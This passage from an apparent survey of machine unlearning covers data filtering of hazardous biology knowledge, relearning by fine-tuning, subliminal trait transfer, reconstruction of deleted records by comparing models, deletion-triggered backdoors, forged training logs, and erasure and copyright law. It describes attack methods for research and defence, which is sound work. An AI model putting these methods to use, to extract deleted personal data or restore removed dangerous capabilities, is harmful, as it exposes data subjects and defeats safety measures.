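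Two models can also disagree about an altered picture when both come from the same distribution, as any two retrainings do. Hsu and colleagues set the retrained model's own ratio to 1 by definition and did not compare it with a second retraining, so some of the 7% may be ordinary variation between retrainings. Most of the methods they tested had no certificate, and the experiments are more informative about those. A developer who checks such a method only on the original pictures can miss disagreements that would appear on slightly altered copies.

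### Matching the test to the observer

A test with a fixed list of questions represents an observer who can ask only those questions. A test with new phrasings and altered pictures represents one who can use a hosted model freely and knows roughly what the developer deleted. A relearning test represents someone who has the weights and can train them, or a customer of a company that fine-tunes its model on request.

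If the company with the pathogen document publishes its model's weights, it needs the relearning test, with a retrained control to interpret the result. If it only lets users query the model, testing with varied questions is more relevant, although it can't cover every question a user might ask. Slow relearning is not enough for the hospital's patient, because Amnesiac's models never relearned, yet anyone with their weights and a few retrained models for comparison could have detected the deletion.

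## What a model trained without the data can still do

The company's language model may still be dangerous even if the deletion passes every test and nobody can tell the model from one that never trained on the pathogen document.

### Listed examples and whole behaviours

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, separate two goals that researchers usually call by one name. Let D be the training data, S the forget set, and S_full the set of all examples in D that show a certain behaviour, including those that nobody has found. The developer gives her deletion procedure only S. The two goals are:

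- Untraining: the result is indistinguishable from a model trained on D without S.
- Unlearning: the result is indistinguishable from a model trained on D without S_full.

In these terms, certified unlearning is a form of untraining. The hospital's patient needs untraining, while the company with the pathogen document needs unlearning.

Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference between untraining and unlearning with a model that has learned to classify shapes. The forget set contains two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still gets both circles right because it has learned from the many other circles in the data, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. After unlearning "being a circle or a star", the model gets every circle and star wrong and every other shape right.

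If the model has memorised none of the examples in the forget set S, untraining hardly changes it, because retraining without them would give nearly the same model. Unlearning the behaviour could still require a large change. Untraining and unlearning also need different tests. A failed membership inference attack on the forget set is evidence of untraining, but the model may retain all the knowledge that the forget set was meant to represent.

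Retraining achieves unlearning only if the developer can list S_full, which she usually cannot do. A few examples do not identify a single behaviour, since three papers on growing a virus could represent that virus, virology or a laboratory technique. Some abilities, such as detecting edges in pictures, come from so much of the data that there is no natural subset to remove. Some relevant examples do not mention the topic, like the sentences that indirectly taught grammar in Dai and colleagues' retraining experiments.

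Relevant text also appears in documents on other subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026) recount in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. They removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights, filtering out either whole documents or individual tokens. After document filtering, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. After token filtering, it did about as well as one trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. Much of the document-filtered model's medical knowledge probably came from passages in the documents that the filter kept.

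Even a perfect deletion can be useless if the developer's list of corrupted data is incomplete. If an attacker plants 500 documents and the developer finds half of them, retraining without those still leaves 250 in the training data, which was enough for a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Triantafillou and colleagues cite 2024 tests in which methods designed for untraining failed badly when the developer knew only part of the corrupted data.

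An alternative that relies less on the list is to direct what the model learns from labelled dangerous text into a reserved set of weights, then remove those weights before release. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that unlabelled dangerous examples also mainly changed the reserved weights. When some labels were wrong, this approach removed more of the unwanted knowledge than filtering did.

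Even with a complete list, a deleted ability can return in three ways: the model infers the missing information from the remaining data, somebody supplies it in the prompt, or somebody trains the model further. Counterfactual equivalence was never meant to block these, because all three also work on a model that never saw the data.

### Inference from the remaining data

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, carried out the counterfactual run itself:

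1. Train a language model from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text.
2. Give it the first 25 tokens of each training document, and record every case in which it produces the next 25 exactly. Their main model, with 1.6 billion weights, did this for 151,598 documents.
3. Delete every exact copy of those 50-token sequences from the data.
4. Train a new model from scratch on what is left, and repeat the test.

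The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. Liu and colleagues searched the original data for text resembling a random sample of the completed sequences and found near-duplicates of every one, which the deletion had left in place. Many came from templates, such as a genealogy site that repeats the same questions for every surname.

A stricter filter deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences. This removed about 31% of the training data, but the retrained model still completed about 1% of the sequences, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues found no case of a model creatively reinventing a passage, so the 40% mainly reflects how hard it is to define which copies of a text to delete.

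An attacker can exploit this difficulty. Liu and colleagues took texts too recent for the models to have seen, including part of a newspaper article, and made up to 2,000 altered copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones. After fine-tuning on such copies, even a model with half a billion weights could complete the original word for word. A developer who searches her data for passages from the original may find none.

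Models can also infer facts that no single document states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this with five tasks in which the evidence was spread over many training documents. In one, a model worked out that an unnamed city was Paris and used this to answer further questions. The ability was unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complex structures. But the tests used models from 2024, so these failures are weak evidence about current models.

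The evidence from biology is mixed. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences with and without those from viruses. They then used the models to rank mutations in viral proteins by their effects, and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the correlation between the two rose by 0.196 with viral proteins in the training data and by 0.071 without them. The filtered models therefore improved about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones, though the uncertainty is wide (13% to 60%).

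However, when Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, performance on the remaining families hardly fell. The models evidently depended on data from each family and did not easily make up for missing data with data from other families.

*ViroBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of DNA, tests a model with seven billion weights whose training data contained no viral sequences. The model was still highly competitive at classifying viruses. *ViroBench* suggests this is because the genomes of host organisms contain stretches of viral DNA. Labelled examples of viruses may also have helped, since the benchmark splits its viruses by genus or date into training and test sets.

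In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on dangerous knowledge in language models. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could be misused, then removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed 8% to 9% of the documents. In a gentler version, a trained classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens.

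The filtered models scored no better than chance on questions about this material when they could not see a list of possible answers. Their general abilities showed no decline. So at this scale, the models did not reconstruct the missing knowledge from the remaining data. The questions used harmless facts as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and the models were weaker than others of their size, so a stronger model might infer more.

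Filtering seems to work less well for tendencies such as writing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained without toxic text, and then given safety training, were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on such text. Their explanation is that a model needs precise facts to describe a laboratory method but not to be abusive. For such tendencies, a model trained without the data may be less safe.

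A model trained without medical data can still learn to refuse medical questions, but this may depend on how the data was filtered. Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered model refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

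### Data written by a model that saw the input

The remaining data may include text that another model wrote. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that such text can pass on a trait without mentioning it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the experiment and repeat it with variations in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). A teacher model instructed to love cats continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators. They fine-tune a student model on the rest, without the instruction, and ask it for its favourite animal. In some cases, the student names cats far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

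Nief and colleagues found the effect to be fragile. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. With a teacher model that favored wolves, the share of the student's answers mentioning wolves rose from 9% to 50% at the add-on size that worked best. The share was only 13% when they left out the standard opening instruction that the student had seen during fine-tuning. The effect was weaker with smaller and larger add-ons, and it disappeared when they trained all the student's weights.

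They conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. That fits the open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning them through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not publish the fine-tuning method that service uses, so outsiders cannot check whether the same explanation applies. With a different opening instruction, used in both fine-tuning and testing, the effect was strong enough that 98% of the student's answers mentioned wolves.

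Suppose the company used an older model, trained on the pathogen document, to write practice questions for a new one. The company deletes the document and retrains the new model on everything else, including the questions. The result is exactly equivalent to a run that omits the document and keeps everything else fixed. But if the document had never existed, the older model and its questions would have been different.

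Suppose the clerk's ten records are nine 1s and one 11, and he fills in a missing eleventh value with their mean, which is 2. He then deletes the 11, leaving nine 1s and a 2, with a mean of 1.1. If the 11 had never been there, he would have filled in a 1, and the mean would be 1.0. Retraining from scratch does not remove the difference, because the 2 is still in the data.

A promise that a model "never saw" an input therefore has to cover data produced by models that did see it. The company would also have to delete the practice questions, or replace them with questions written by a model that never saw the document. Searching the questions for the pathogen's name would catch explicit references, but in subliminal learning, a trait can pass between models through text that has no detectable sign of it.

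There is an exception if the older model already had a guarantee from differential privacy or certified deletion when it wrote the questions. The questions are then post-processing, so the guarantee covers them too.

### Information in the prompt

A model trained without a document can still read it when someone pastes it into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of biology papers. Models trained on filtered data did well when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer. Retraining without the document cannot prevent this, because it removes the model's knowledge of the document but not its ability to read.

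O'Brien and colleagues note that somebody who can find the document can also read it without the model's help, which limits the harm. This can even be useful to a company that hosts its own model, which could give trusted researchers a version connected to a database of sensitive papers and deny everyone else access to it.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which is further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. The treated models resisted answering even when given the abstract. They behaved somewhat as if the abstract were not in the context, and a guarantee of that behaviour would be separate from the one about training data. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on biology papers and then supplied the abstract, every defence failed, alone or in combination.

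### Further training

Even with a certificate on the weights, a model that has had the data removed can relearn the material about as easily as a model retrained without the data can learn it. The company's protection therefore depends on how slowly the retrained model learns.

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on the biology documents for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Those safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, although it quickly undid circuit breaking.

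This is still a small obstacle for someone who has the data. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack takes about ten hours on one high-end processor and costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the harder part, since the dataset they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. For proteins, most of the data is public, and Maiwald and colleagues restored the viral abilities of their largest filtered model for at most $79.

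Harmless data can also restore part of an ability. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone. This closed 63% of its gap to the original unfiltered model on viral proteins, and 33% on a separate set of viral tests. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one stayed behind.

A model that differs from the counterfactual run can be harder to retrain. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from the training data and then used some of them in reverse. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting those documents. They compared the result with three other models of about one billion weights. In the table, the losses are the increase over an unfiltered model, and the last column gives the amount of medical text each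 model needed to predict such text as well as the unfiltered one:

| Method | Loss on medical questions | Loss on biology questions | Tokens to recover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with reverse steps | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

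The reverse steps made recovery about 20 times as slow as it was with document filtering alone, with a small extra loss in biology. RMU, an unlearning method applied after training, made the model even worse at medical questions, but the damage was almost as easy to undo as the effect of filtering.

All the recovery figures are much smaller than the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' attack, but the experiments use models of different sizes and measure different things. A model may learn to predict medical prose long before it can answer factual questions. Even the 2.09 million tokens are only 0.01% of what the model had trained on. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model from a single random seed and used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so the 20-fold gain may not carry over to other subjects or larger models.

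If it does, the company with the pathogen document should prefer a model that anyone can distinguish from the counterfactual run. But the hospital should not use this method for its patient, because a model unusually bad at predicting her record would reveal that the hospital once had it.

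## Attacks on deletions that satisfy the definition

Even a perfect deletion can expose the hospital's patient. Retraining from scratch without her record gives the hospital a model exactly equivalent to one that never used the record. This protects her under three assumptions, each of which can fail: observers see only the new model, nobody else's deletion request depended on an earlier model, and the hospital really did retrain.

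### Comparing the models before and after

The clerk publishes a mean of 2 for ten people. One person leaves, and he publishes a mean of 1 for the other nine. Anyone who saved the first mean and knows both counts can calculate the value of the person who left as 10 × 2 − 9 × 1 = 11. With only the first mean, an observer would have to know the sum of the other nine values.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, tried this on classifiers. Their attacker can only query the model, before and after full retraining without one record. To learn what a deletion looks like, the attacker trains imitation models on similar data, retrains them without certain records, and trains a second classifier to recognise the resulting changes in the answers. The scores below give the probability that the attack ranks a deleted record above one that was never in the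 data, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Data | Model attacked | Attack on the old model only | Attack on both models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census incomes | Decision tree | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Instagram check-ins in New York | Logistic regression | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | DenseNet | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Handwritten digits | Small convolutional network | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The records in the first two rows were safe from an ordinary membership inference attack until they were deleted. The attack failed on the handwritten digits. Each model had trained on only 5,000 records, so a single record probably mattered more than it would in a large model.

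An attacker who has the weights can do more than detect a record. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, start with linear regression. Removing a record moves the weights in a direction that depends on the record's gradient, and in linear regression that gradient is its list of features, x, multiplied by a single number. If β⁺ and β⁻ are the weights with and without the record, then

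C · (β⁺ − β⁻) = α · x,

where C describes how the features vary together in the training data and α is an unknown number. The attacker estimates C from public data about similar people and multiplies it by the change in the weights. One feature always has the value 1, so rescaling the result to make that feature 1 removes α. This is the influence formula run backwards, from a change in the weights to the record that caused it.

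On US census data from three states, the attack reconstructed the deleted people's features almost perfectly, although a leading membership inference attack on a single linear model did little better than guessing. The method is only approximate for other kinds of loss. On simple image classifiers, it still produced pictures that closely resembled the deleted ones. On some models, however, it did no better than picking the public record whose prediction had changed most.

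Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, attacked language models. They fine-tuned two pretrained models on a set of texts, then went back to the pretrained weights and fine-tuned again without 10% of the texts. Their attacker knows the beginning of a deleted text and can see both models' probabilities for the next token. The attacker picks the token with the highest value of

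log p_new + w · (log p_old − log p_new),

where w is greater than 1, after excluding tokens that the old model considers extremely unlikely. Suppose a patient's deleted record continues with "asthma". The old model gives "asthma" a probability of 20% and "diabetes" 30%, while the new model gives them 2% and 30%. The old model alone would lead the attacker to guess diabetes. With w = 2, the score is the logarithm of p_old²/p_new, which is 2 for "asthma" and 0.3 for "diabetes", so the attacker picks the right word.

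These are the percentages of deleted passages that the attacker completed word for word:

| Deleted texts | Model | New model only | Old model only | Both models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| News articles | Llama 2 7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| Invented biographies | Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| Invented biographies | Llama 2 7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
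| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| Biology papers | Llama 2 7B | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

On simulated patient notes, the attacker extracted nothing from the retrained model alone, 14% from the old model alone and 21% from both together. The retrained model leaks almost nothing by itself, as the definition requires. Much of the leak comes from the old model, and deletion adds the remaining 7 percentage points. The models were trained on a small dataset for two or three passes, so these rates may not carry over to text that appears only once in pretraining.

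People who never requested deletion can lose privacy too. Both *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) and *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) find that comparing the model before and after a deletion makes it easier to identify records that stayed in it.

Withdrawing the old model helps only if nobody has saved it or its outputs. Chen and colleagues stopped their attack by releasing only the predicted label, without probabilities. But the 2024 survey *Machine Unlearning* (not Bourtoule and colleagues' paper of the same title) describes a later attack that needs only labels. It slightly alters the record and compares the two models' predictions.

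Differential privacy is more dependable if the developer uses it from the start. If the clerk had added noise with a standard deviation of 9.7 to both means, the attacker's calculation would have had a typical error of about 130. The second mean doesn't use the record of the person who left, so the first mean's guarantee of ε = 0.5 covers the pair. Wu and colleagues tried adding noise only when retraining. Enough noise reduced the attack's success to roughly what the old model alone allowed, but the retrained model then did little better on its own training texts than the original pretrained model.

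### Requests that depend on earlier releases

People may request deletion because of what a model reveals about them. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives an example in which a company processes everyone's requests and publishes the final version of its model, which then repeats Bob's personal information. If Bob can't request deletion in response to that version, he has no remedy, so developers can't simply refuse requests that depend on a release.

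Such requests break the exactness of sharded retraining. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* shows this with a dataset that contains every example twice. The developer splits it at random into three shards and trains a model on each. Each model correctly labels only the examples in its shard, and the three models vote. The vote is right when an example's two copies are in different shards, as happens for about two-thirds of examples. If people then delete exactly the examples that the vote gets right, every remaining example has both copies in one shard. Only one of the three models labels it correctly, so accuracy falls to zero. Retraining with new random shards would bring accuracy back to about two-thirds. An observer can therefore easily distinguish the result from a retrained model, even though the developer carried out every deletion correctly.

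Gupta and colleagues found the same weakness in image classifiers. They used each model's confidence to guess which examples were in its shard, then deleted the examples they attributed to half of the shards. The models for those shards became less accurate than the others more than 50% of the time, whereas with full retraining this would happen 50% of the time.

Their repair applies differential privacy to the random choices that decide which record goes into which shard, not to the records themselves. The published answers then reveal little about the split, so nobody can choose requests based on it. Each answer uses up part of a privacy budget, and the developer retrains everything when the budget runs out. The theorem's constants are too large for it to be useful in most realistic settings. In the experiments, however, modest noise during training stopped the attack and reduced accuracy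 only slightly.

Full retraining avoids the problem with shards, but *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) shows that it can still reveal a deleted record. Suppose a database contains either −2, −1 and 2, or −2, 1 and 2, and its owner publishes the sum. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative value requests deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a positive value does. The first database sums to −1, so the two negative records are deleted and the new sum is 2. The second sums to 1, so the two positive records are deleted and the new sum is −2. Someone who knows how people react can tell from the new sum alone whether the deleted record was −1 or 1.

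The new sum is exactly what retraining on the remaining data gives. But the remaining data depends on the deleted record, because that record influenced who else left. Chourasia and Shah prove that, with a longer series of requests, an attacker can identify a deleted record with near certainty from one later release. After the tenth request, the probability is at least 99.2%.

They repair this by also protecting the people who stay. Suppose a deletion method has a guarantee of ε_d when people choose their requests in advance, and every release has a privacy guarantee of ε_p for the records still in the data. If requests can react to p earlier releases, the guarantee becomes

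ε_d + p · ε_p.

Both ε_d and ε_p are Rényi versions of ε, which limit a kind of average of the privacy loss. With ε_d = 0.5, ε_p = 0.1 and ten earlier releases, the total is 1.5. Chourasia and Shah also prove that some privacy for the remaining records is necessary, so a developer who deletes perfectly but trains without privacy can't give this guarantee.

### Hidden state and accumulating error

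A developer can save work by keeping unpublished material between deletions, such as a noise-free version of the model. Chourasia and Shah prove that such a method can meet its guarantee for each release and still completely reveal a deleted record over many releases.

The clerk can make this mistake too. After deleting the 11, he keeps his estimate of 1.1, and each time someone asks for the mean he publishes 1.1 plus fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.97. Each number alone satisfies the certificate with ε = 0.5. But an observer who averages 10,000 of them reduces the noise to about 0.01, which is enough to tell 1.1 from the correct value of 1.0. If she knows the other nine values, she can also recover the 11 to within about 1, because the clerk's estimate is 0.99 plus a hundredth of the deleted value.

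One repair is to keep no hidden state and start each update from the last published model, as Benarroch and colleagues' certificate for sequences of deletions requires. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) connects deletion to history independence, which requires that what a system stores depend on its current data, not on the data's history. It proves that a version of history independence also gives a deletion guarantee when requests depend on earlier releases.

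Discarding the hidden state has a cost, because the noise in each published model carries over into the next deletion. Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, calculate how many Newton steps each deletion then needs to keep the error under control:

| What the developer keeps | Certificate for each release | Certificate for the whole sequence |
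| --- | --- | --- |
| An unpublished model without noise | 1 step | 2 steps |
| Only the published model | 2 steps | 3 steps |

A certificate for the whole sequence rules out the averaging attack, but for a given error the noise has to grow with the square root of the number of releases. For 10,000 releases, the clerk would need noise with a standard deviation of 97 instead of 0.97. An extra Newton step avoids most of this increase by making the error much smaller. The results cover a class of regularised linear models, including logistic regression, and deletions in a fixed order.

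Even the certificate for the whole sequence does not guarantee protection against before-and-after comparisons. It compares the published models with a sequence of retrained models that have the same noise. In that sequence, the first model is still trained on the data of the second person to leave and the second model is not, so the two differ in the same revealing way. The added noise may hide this difference.

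### Deletion as a weapon

An attacker can also be the one requesting deletion. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes an attack on image classifiers in which the attacker contributes some training data that plants a backdoor and other data that masks it, so the model behaves normally when the developer tests it. The attacker later asks the developer to delete some of the masking data, and the deletion activates the backdoor.

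Suppose the clerk publishes only whether the mean is above 5. Seven honest people each have the value 5, and an attacker adds one 11 and two 1s. The mean is 4.8, so the answer is "no", as it would be for the honest records alone. The attacker then withdraws the two 1s. The mean of the remaining eight records is 5.75, so the answer changes to "yes".

The clerk's deletion is exact, but a run without the two 1s still includes the 11. A certificate for the deleted records doesn't help, because the counterfactual run has the backdoor too. The developer needs to compare her model with a run that omits everything the attacker contributed. She could delete all of a contributor's data whenever they withdraw any of it, though this fails if the attacker uses several accounts. Private training limits the effect of the planted records if there are only a few. She should repeat her safety tests after each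 deletion, because the earlier results apply to a different model.

### Forged training records

In the attacks so far, the developer deletes honestly. Suppose a regulator asks the developer to prove that it retrained its model without the pathogen document. One proposed form of evidence is a training log, which lists the weights and the batch of examples at every step. The regulator repeats some steps and checks that each one leads to the next set of weights, allowing small differences because processors round numbers differently.

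Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* how a dishonest company could pass this check without retraining. The company takes the log of the original run and replaces each batch that contained the document with a batch that doesn't contain it but has almost the same average gradient. If the model estimates a mean, for example, the records 11 and 1 can replace 5 and 7, because both pairs average 6 and move the estimate by the same amount. The forged log describes a plausible run without the document that ends at the weights the company already had.

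The same weights can therefore come from data with or without the document, so inspecting them can't establish what the company did. Thudi and colleagues conclude that deletion is well defined only as a property of the procedure, and that an audit has to examine the procedure. This also applies to certified unlearning, because the proof covers a particular procedure with fresh random noise, and the regulator has to know that the company ran it.

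Forging is harder in practice than this suggests. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), Suliman, Halimi and colleagues measured how much the weights vary when someone honestly repeats a training step. The errors from existing forging methods were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a regulator who sets the tolerance no higher than the honest variation would catch them. A perfect forgery needs a different batch with exactly the same gradient. Such batches can exist, but Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding one made of valid examples, such as pictures with permitted pixel values, may be computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions about the data, that random sampling will almost never produce a suitable example, but this result does not cover a company that deliberately constructs its data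 for forging.

A stronger repair is attested computation, in which trusted hardware or a cryptographic proof confirms which program ran on which data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which can convince a regulator that a computation was correct without revealing the private data, and adds defences against two known forging methods. The regulator still has to check that the company's users get the model the proof covers.

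## What deletion law and copyright law ask for in practice

A patient who asks a hospital to erase her record might expect the hospital's AI model to end up as if she had never been a patient. Most legal duties require less than that, though some require more.

### The right to erasure

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data on certain grounds, such as that they have withdrawn their consent, or that the organisation processed the data unlawfully or no longer needs it. If the organisation has made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others who are processing it about the request. Exceptions include scientific research that the erasure would seriously impair.

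The GDPR's article on erasure doesn't mention trained models. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) notes that whether it covers them is still under debate, though machine-learning researchers often assume it does. Under another article, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, take this to suggest that an organisation may keep the results of that processing, even though a model can memorise its data. Hiding data can be enough to comply. In 2019 the EU's top court required Google to remove certain links from searches for a person's name on the EU versions of its search engine, but not necessarily to delete the information from its storage.

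The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national regulators, addressed AI models in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024). Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous if there is only an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, or obtain such data by querying it. Regulators have to consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. They may therefore expect a model that anyone can download to resist attacks better than one that only employees can use.

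This limits what an observer can extract from one model, without comparing it to a second run. Suppose the clerk used the 11 without permission and published only that the mean of the ten records is not above 5. Nobody can work out the 11 from that answer, so it would probably count as anonymous. The GDPR would then not apply to later uses of the answer, although a regulator could still act against the clerk for using the record.

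If a model is not anonymous, regulators can order a company to erase the unlawfully processed data or, where that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model. The order must be proportionate, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) mentions retraining as a remedy that regulators may take into account.

### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models because of the data used to build them. Its 2019 order against the data firm Cambridge Analytica, quoted by the law firm Mintz (2024), covered any algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part, from" illegally collected Facebook data. In 2021 the FTC gave Everalbum, a photo-storage company, ninety days to destroy all models developed "in whole or in part" with data it had collected illegally. According to Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, an FTC commissioner called this a "course correction"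 because the agency had previously let violators keep such technology.

Whether an order in these words covers a model depends on what the model was made from, not on how closely it matches the model a counterfactual run would have produced. The order would cover the clerk's "no", because he used the 11 to work it out, even though he would have got the same answer without it. It might also cover a model the company had treated with certified unlearning, since that model was made from one trained on the illegal data. A model trained from scratch on lawful data would not be covered, though this is less clear if some of that data came from the old model.

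Destroying the model leaves the company worse off than in the counterfactual run, where it would have had a model trained on its other data. That makes sense if the aim is to take away the profit from unlawful collection. CyberScoop counted five cases up to the FTC's settlements with Amazon over Ring cameras and children's voice recordings. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how other enforcers and litigants have since invoked the remedy, and how its scope has grown beyond unlawfully collected data.

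*US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that the FTC may stop using data and algorithm deletion as a remedy. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador described such deletion as among the "more extreme measures".

European regulators have recently obtained changes by negotiation. In October 2026 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office secured data-protection improvements from ten large AI developers, according to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026). Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* reports that several unnamed companies committed not to train models on private emails and messages in Europe. A company that keeps this promise doesn't need to remove the influence of those messages from its models, because its actual training run already excludes them, as the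 counterfactual run would.

### As if she had never written

Garg and colleagues formalise the right to erasure as deletion-compliance, which compares two runs. In the real run, a user sends data to an organisation, the collector, and later asks it to delete everything she sent. In the ideal run, she never contacts the collector. An environment represents everyone else, as in Canetti's framework. The collector complies if its memory after the deletion and everything the environment has seen have the same, or nearly the same, joint distribution in both runs. This must hold for every user and every environment.

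Erasing a file may not be enough, because if the collector stores files side by side, the gap shows how large the deleted file was and perhaps who owned it. The definition also covers anything the collector derived from the data, which makes it stricter than the GDPR as Garg and colleagues read it. It also forbids passing the data to third parties, which the GDPR can allow if the organisation forwards deletion requests. Garg and colleagues offer a modified version for collectors that share data with others who also delete it on request.

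Some user behaviour makes compliance impossible. Suppose a user registers under her real name, receives a pseudonym computed from it, and then opens a second account under that pseudonym. If she deletes only the first account, the collector can still work out her real name from the second. The definition therefore requires her to delete everything she sent and forbids her to send messages to the environment. It also assumes an honest collector, since a dishonest one could keep a secret copy.

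The clerk fails this test even if he deletes perfectly. Suppose he publishes a mean of 2, then gets a request to delete the 11, and keeps only the sum and count of the other nine records. His memory is exactly what it would have been if the tenth person had never come. But everyone else saw a mean of 2, and in the ideal run they would have seen 1.

Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, object that the definition requires privacy as well as deletion. A collector fails if it leaks a single bit about the user to anyone else, which rules out social networks and messaging services, whose purpose is to pass on what users write. Garg and colleagues describe a compliant collector that trains a model and deletes records from it, but Godin and Lamontagne point out that this collector has no public interface for predictions.

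Their alternative depends only on what the collector retains. It requires a simulator, a program that takes as input everything the environment saw and produces a memory state indistinguishable from the collector's real one. If such a program exists, the collector's memory contains nothing about the user beyond what the outside world already has. The clerk now passes, because anyone who knows the other nine records can compute their sum and count. A collector also passes if it uses only history-independent data structures. Godin and Lamontagne suggest that a company could publish its simulator so that auditors can test the claim.

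However, the weaker definition can be too lenient. The nine 1s and the published mean of 2 determine the missing value, so the simulator could compute the 11. A clerk who always published the exact mean could therefore keep the 11 in a drawer and still pass, which someone who wants the record gone would hardly call deletion. Neither definition covers other people's posts about the person requesting deletion, which are often what people want removed from the internet.

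### Independent creation

Copyright law relates more directly to counterfactual runs. In the US, an author who sues for infringement must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. If two poets who have never heard of each other write the same poem, neither has infringed, as the Supreme Court explained in 1991.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turn this into a bound on a model's outputs. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model answers prompt x with y, and s(y|x) the probability for a "safe" model trained without access to a certain work. The model is k-near access-free if, for every protected work, prompt and output,

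log₂ (p(y|x) / s(y|x)) ≤ k.

Adding up the probabilities of all outputs V that are substantially similar to the work gives

p(V|x) ≤ 2^k · s(V|x).

If the safe model would produce something similar to a copyrighted work by chance once in a trillion answers, a model with k = 10 does so at most about once in a billion. The bound resembles differential privacy, but it covers only the model's answers and limits only how much more likely an answer can become, not how much less likely. A model could store the whole work in its weights and satisfy the bound as long as it never reproduced the work. Vyas and colleagues argue that this suits copyright because a few leaked bits are unlikely to amount to a copied poem, even though they can reveal a patient's diagnosis.

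Their construction needs no added noise:

1. Split the training data in two so that each protected work is in only one part.
2. Train a model on each part. Call their output probabilities q₁ and q₂.
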